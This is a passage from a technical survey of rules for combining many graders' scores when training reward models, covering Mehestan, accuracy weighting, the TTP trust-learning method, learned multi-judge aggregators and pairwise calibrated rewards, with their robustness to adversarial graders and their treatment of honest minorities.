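Mehestan uses L/7 at each stage so that no grader can change a final score by more than L in total. Without this limit, a hostile grader could shrink other people's scales until their preferences hardly counted.

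Allouah and colleagues prove that Mehestan recovers preferences that all graders share, provided that every pair of graders can be compared and each output has at least

(8/L) × (largest gap between true scores / smallest non-zero gap)²

graders. The four answers in the example have a largest gap four times the smallest, so L = 0.1 requires 1,280 graders per answer.

The researchers' tests were much smaller, with 150 simulated voters and 300 alternatives. Honest voters shared the same true preferences but used random scales. Half of them never scored the best fifth of the alternatives, and the other half never scored the worst fifth. Mehestan recovered the true scores when voters scored enough alternatives, but the median failed with or without separate rescaling. When votes were very sparse, separate rescaling did better, probably because too few voters had scored the same alternatives.

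In the attack test, malicious voters scored every alternative, all using the same set of random scores, while honest voters scored only about 8% of the alternatives. If a tenth of the voters were malicious, a typical alternative would have about 15 malicious scores and 11 honest ones. Mehestan tolerated malicious voters better with L = 0.1 than with no limit on individual influence. But random scores are a mild attack, and the researchers leave open whether honest voting is a good strategy under their rule. When honest people disagree, the final QRMed also treats a minority much as a median does.

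### Weights learned from past behaviour

If a developer knows how often each grader is right, the best rule gives more weight to the more accurate graders. If the votes are yes/no, errors are independent, and both answers are equally likely beforehand, a grader who is right with probability p should have the weight log(p/(1 − p)). The weight is 1.39 at 80% accuracy, 4.60 at 99%, and zero at 50%. Below 50% it is negative, because a vote that is usually wrong is informative when reversed.

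The developer can estimate p from answers whose correct grades are known. Without such answers, the developer usually starts from the majority's verdicts, weights each grader by how often they agree with those verdicts, recomputes the verdicts with these weights, and repeats.

Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, learn weights and rewards together from comparisons. Their method, TTP, models the chance that expert k prefers output i to output j as

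σ(aₖ × [R(i) − R(j)]),

where σ is the same function as in R3M, R is a reward model that all experts share, and aₖ is the trust in expert k. Training raises the trust in experts who agree with the current reward model and lowers it for those who don't. If the trust becomes negative, the method reverses that expert's choices. It rescales the values so that the largest has size 1.

The data can't show which experts are honest. If we reverse the sign of the reward and of every trust value, the model predicts the same choices. TTP therefore starts with equal trust and a reward of zero for everything, so the first training step follows the majority. The table shows how often the learned reward had the right sign in 200 simulated runs.

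| Experts | Reward starts at zero | Reward starts at large random values |
|---|---|---|
| 3 reliable, 1 random | 100% | 18% |
| 3 reliable, 1 adversarial | 100% | 36% |
| 1 reliable, 3 adversarial | 0% | 62.5% |

With ten experts, TTP found the right direction in about 99% of runs whenever reliable experts outnumbered adversarial ones, and it failed once adversaries were the majority. The researchers then used it to train simulated robots with three reliable experts and one who always reversed the true preference. On a task of sweeping an object into a hole, TTP succeeded about 85% of the time, compared with 100% for training on the true reward. The best of the other robust methods succeeded roughly half as often as TTP, and training with equal weights hardly ever succeeded.

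A consistent adversary can be more useful than an expert who answers at random. On a simulated walking task with 500 comparisons, the score was 533 with two reliable experts, two random ones and an adversary. It was 263 when a third random expert replaced the adversary. The advantage disappeared by 3,000 comparisons. Trimming can't use an adversary's grades in this way, because it doesn't take into account who gave each grade.

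### How records can mislead

When votes are weighted by past accuracy, an attacker can build up a high weight by grading honestly and then lie. Three honest graders who are each right 80% of the time have a combined weight of 4.16. An attacker who has been right 99% of the time has a weight of 4.60 and can outvote all three with a single lie. In an unweighted vote, the attacker would lose by three to one.

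Hosseini and colleagues tested part-time adversaries, who reversed their choices a quarter or half of the time and were otherwise reliable. Their trust values ended near zero or slightly positive, so TTP gave their choices little weight. Each expert has a single trust value for all topics, so an attacker who lies only about one rare topic would probably keep much more trust.

The same limitation hurts honest minorities. Suppose a grader with a nut allergy disagrees with the majority on 20 of 100 answers, all of them recipes, while the other graders each disagree on 5. If the developer treats the majority as correct, her weight is 1.39 and each of theirs is 2.94. She has less than half the influence of any other grader, even on questions about grammar. Trimming would discard her grades only where they were extreme.

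Under TTP, someone whose sincere preferences are the opposite of the majority's looks exactly like an adversary. The method would reverse her choices and train the model towards what she dislikes. The experiments can't show this harm because all their reliable experts share one true reward.

### Learning the rule from reference grades

Reference grades remove the need for an honest majority among the judges. In *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System*, Sprejer, Avalos and colleagues (2025) had ten AI judges each score 2,000 answers on a different quality, such as truthfulness or clarity. For the reference grades, a language model played 14 characters, including a child, a professor and a chief executive, and one randomly chosen character graded each answer. The researchers trained models on 80% of the data to predict the reference grade from the ten scores.

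| Rule | Share of variance explained (R²) |
|---|---|
| Best single judge | 0.353 |
| Mean of ten judges | 0.498 |
| Linear regression | 0.544 |
| Sum of one learned curve per judge | 0.575 |
| Small neural network | 0.578 |

The linear regression only rescales a single score or the judges' mean, so it can't change how the mean ranks answers, and GRPO cancels the rescaling. More than half of the neural network's advantage over the mean would therefore make no difference to training.

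Part of the unexplained variance comes from the characters' different tastes. When the reference was the average grade of all 14 characters, the learned curves explained 69.5% of the variance. These models minimise squared error, so they estimate the average reference grade. The models can represent a minority's interests if its members supply reference grades and the judges' scores reflect what matters to those members.

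The learned rules performed well when the researchers distorted the judges' scales, while R² for the plain mean fell by up to 40%. Bad reference grades hurt the learned rules more. R² stayed above 0.50 when 30% of the characters gave noisy grades, but dropped below 0.40 when half gave systematically biased or compressed grades. The study used no human grades, so the results may partly reflect agreement among language models.

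The harmlessness judge made one of the smallest contributions to the learned curves. Sprejer and colleagues measured importance by statistical significance, which doesn't show how large a judge's effect is, and harmful answers may have been rare in the sample. Still, a rule that minimises average error tends to give little weight to a judge that matters only in rare cases.

### Keeping the disagreement

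A developer can also avoid reducing a panel's grades to one number. In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) train several reward models and give each a weight. The set is pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of answers, the models that score the first answer higher have a total weight equal to the share of people who prefer it. When 70% of people prefer one answer, a single reward model can only rank that answer above or below the other. Two models can reproduce the split if one with a weight of 0.7 ranks it above and one with a weight of 0.3 ranks it below.

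Each reward model then trains its own policy. The system can show users answers from all the policies, let them choose a policy, or pick one at random according to the weights.

Suppose 90% of people prefer output A and 10% prefer output B. If users choose for themselves, the majority get a 7 from A and the minority get a 6.5 from B. The average is 6.95, which is better than giving everyone A (6.3) or B (6.5). If attackers invented the minority, no real user needs B and everyone can get a 7 from A. Letting users choose therefore avoids the identification problem in this case, but only if they know which one suits them. If the developer instead picks A at random 90% of the time and B 10% of the time, the average is 6.32 when the minority is real, because comparisons don't record how badly A harms the minority.

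A small set of models can be enough. If we draw m people at random and use their preferences as the reward models, the expected squared error for a pair is at most 1/(4m). Some set of 25 models therefore has a typical error of at most 10 percentage points. This doesn't tell us how to find such a set, and Halpern and colleagues prove that finding a perfectly calibrated set is computationally hard in general.

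They trained up to eight models one after another, each on the error left by the previous ones. On four data sets, two to four models matched people's choices better than any single ranking could, and the gains tapered off at around six models.

Halpern and colleagues also ask whether a developer can remove reward models with extreme views. They define a model's disagreement score as the chance that it disagrees with a random person about a random pair. Let D be the lowest score that any reward model could achieve, and let t be the set's typical calibration error. For any β ≥ 2, they call a model an outlier if its score exceeds

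βD + (β + 1)t.

Outliers provably have at most 1/(β − 1) of the total weight, and removing them raises the typical error to at most t + 1/(β − 1). A developer can find the outliers by comparing each model with the whole set, without collecting more human choices.

This guarantee is useful when people nearly always agree. With D = 2%, t = 1% and β = 11, a model is an outlier if it disagrees with people more than 34% of the time. Outliers hold at most a tenth of the weight, and the typical error without them is at most 11 percentage points. When people disagree more, the guarantee is very weak. In MultiPref, one of the four data sets, an average of 63% of annotators sided with the majority, so D is around 37%. Even at β = 2.5, a model is an outlier only if it disagrees more than 92% of the time, and the limit on outliers' weight is two thirds.

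Pruning can also remove an honest minority whose views differ consistently from everyone else's. The theorem limits how much this changes the overall shares, but it doesn't show that the removed views were mistaken.

### The rules compared

In the table, n is the number of graders, b is the number of bad ones, and g is the number of grades that a rule drops or pulls in at each end. "Nearly half" refers to protection against unlimited shifts, but bad grades can still move the result by a limited amount.

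| Rule | What it estimates | Bad grades it withstands | What it must know beforehand | Treatment of an honest minority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | Average grade | None, though on a scale of length S they shift it by at most bS/n | Nothing | Counts in full |
| Trimmed mean | Average of the middle grades | g | A limit on the number of bad grades | Drops its grades if they are extreme and few |
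| Median | Middle grade | Nearly half | Nothing | Ignores how far its grades lie from the middle |
| Winsorised mean | Average with the extremes pulled in | g | A limit on the number of bad grades | Understates its grades if they are extreme and few |
| Huber's estimator | A value between mean and median | Nearly half | The distance k | Limits each grader's pull to k |
| Geometric median | Centre of the grades on several attributes | Nearly half | Comparable scales for the attributes | Limits each grader's pull |
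| QRMed | Median, drawn towards a default | Any number, with a shift of at most bL | L and a default score | Much like the median |
| LRMean | Average grade, once the panel is large enough | Any number, with a shift of at most bL | L and a default score | Counts in full in large panels |
| Mehestan | QRMed of grades on a common scale | Any number, with a shift of at most bL | L and outputs that graders share | Much like the median |
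| Pessimistic Median of MLEs | Policy that suits the median weight for each feature | A minority on each feature | The relevant features | Can outvote it on every feature |
| TTP | Reward that fits the majority's choices | Fewer adversaries than reliable experts | Who made each choice | May ignore or reverse its choices |
| Learned aggregator | Average reference grade | Depends on the judges and the training data | Reliable reference grades | Counts if the reference grades include it |
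| Pairwise calibrated rewards | Share of people who prefer each answer | None, though they shift each share by at most b/n | Several people's choices per pair | Keeps its share unless the developer prunes it |
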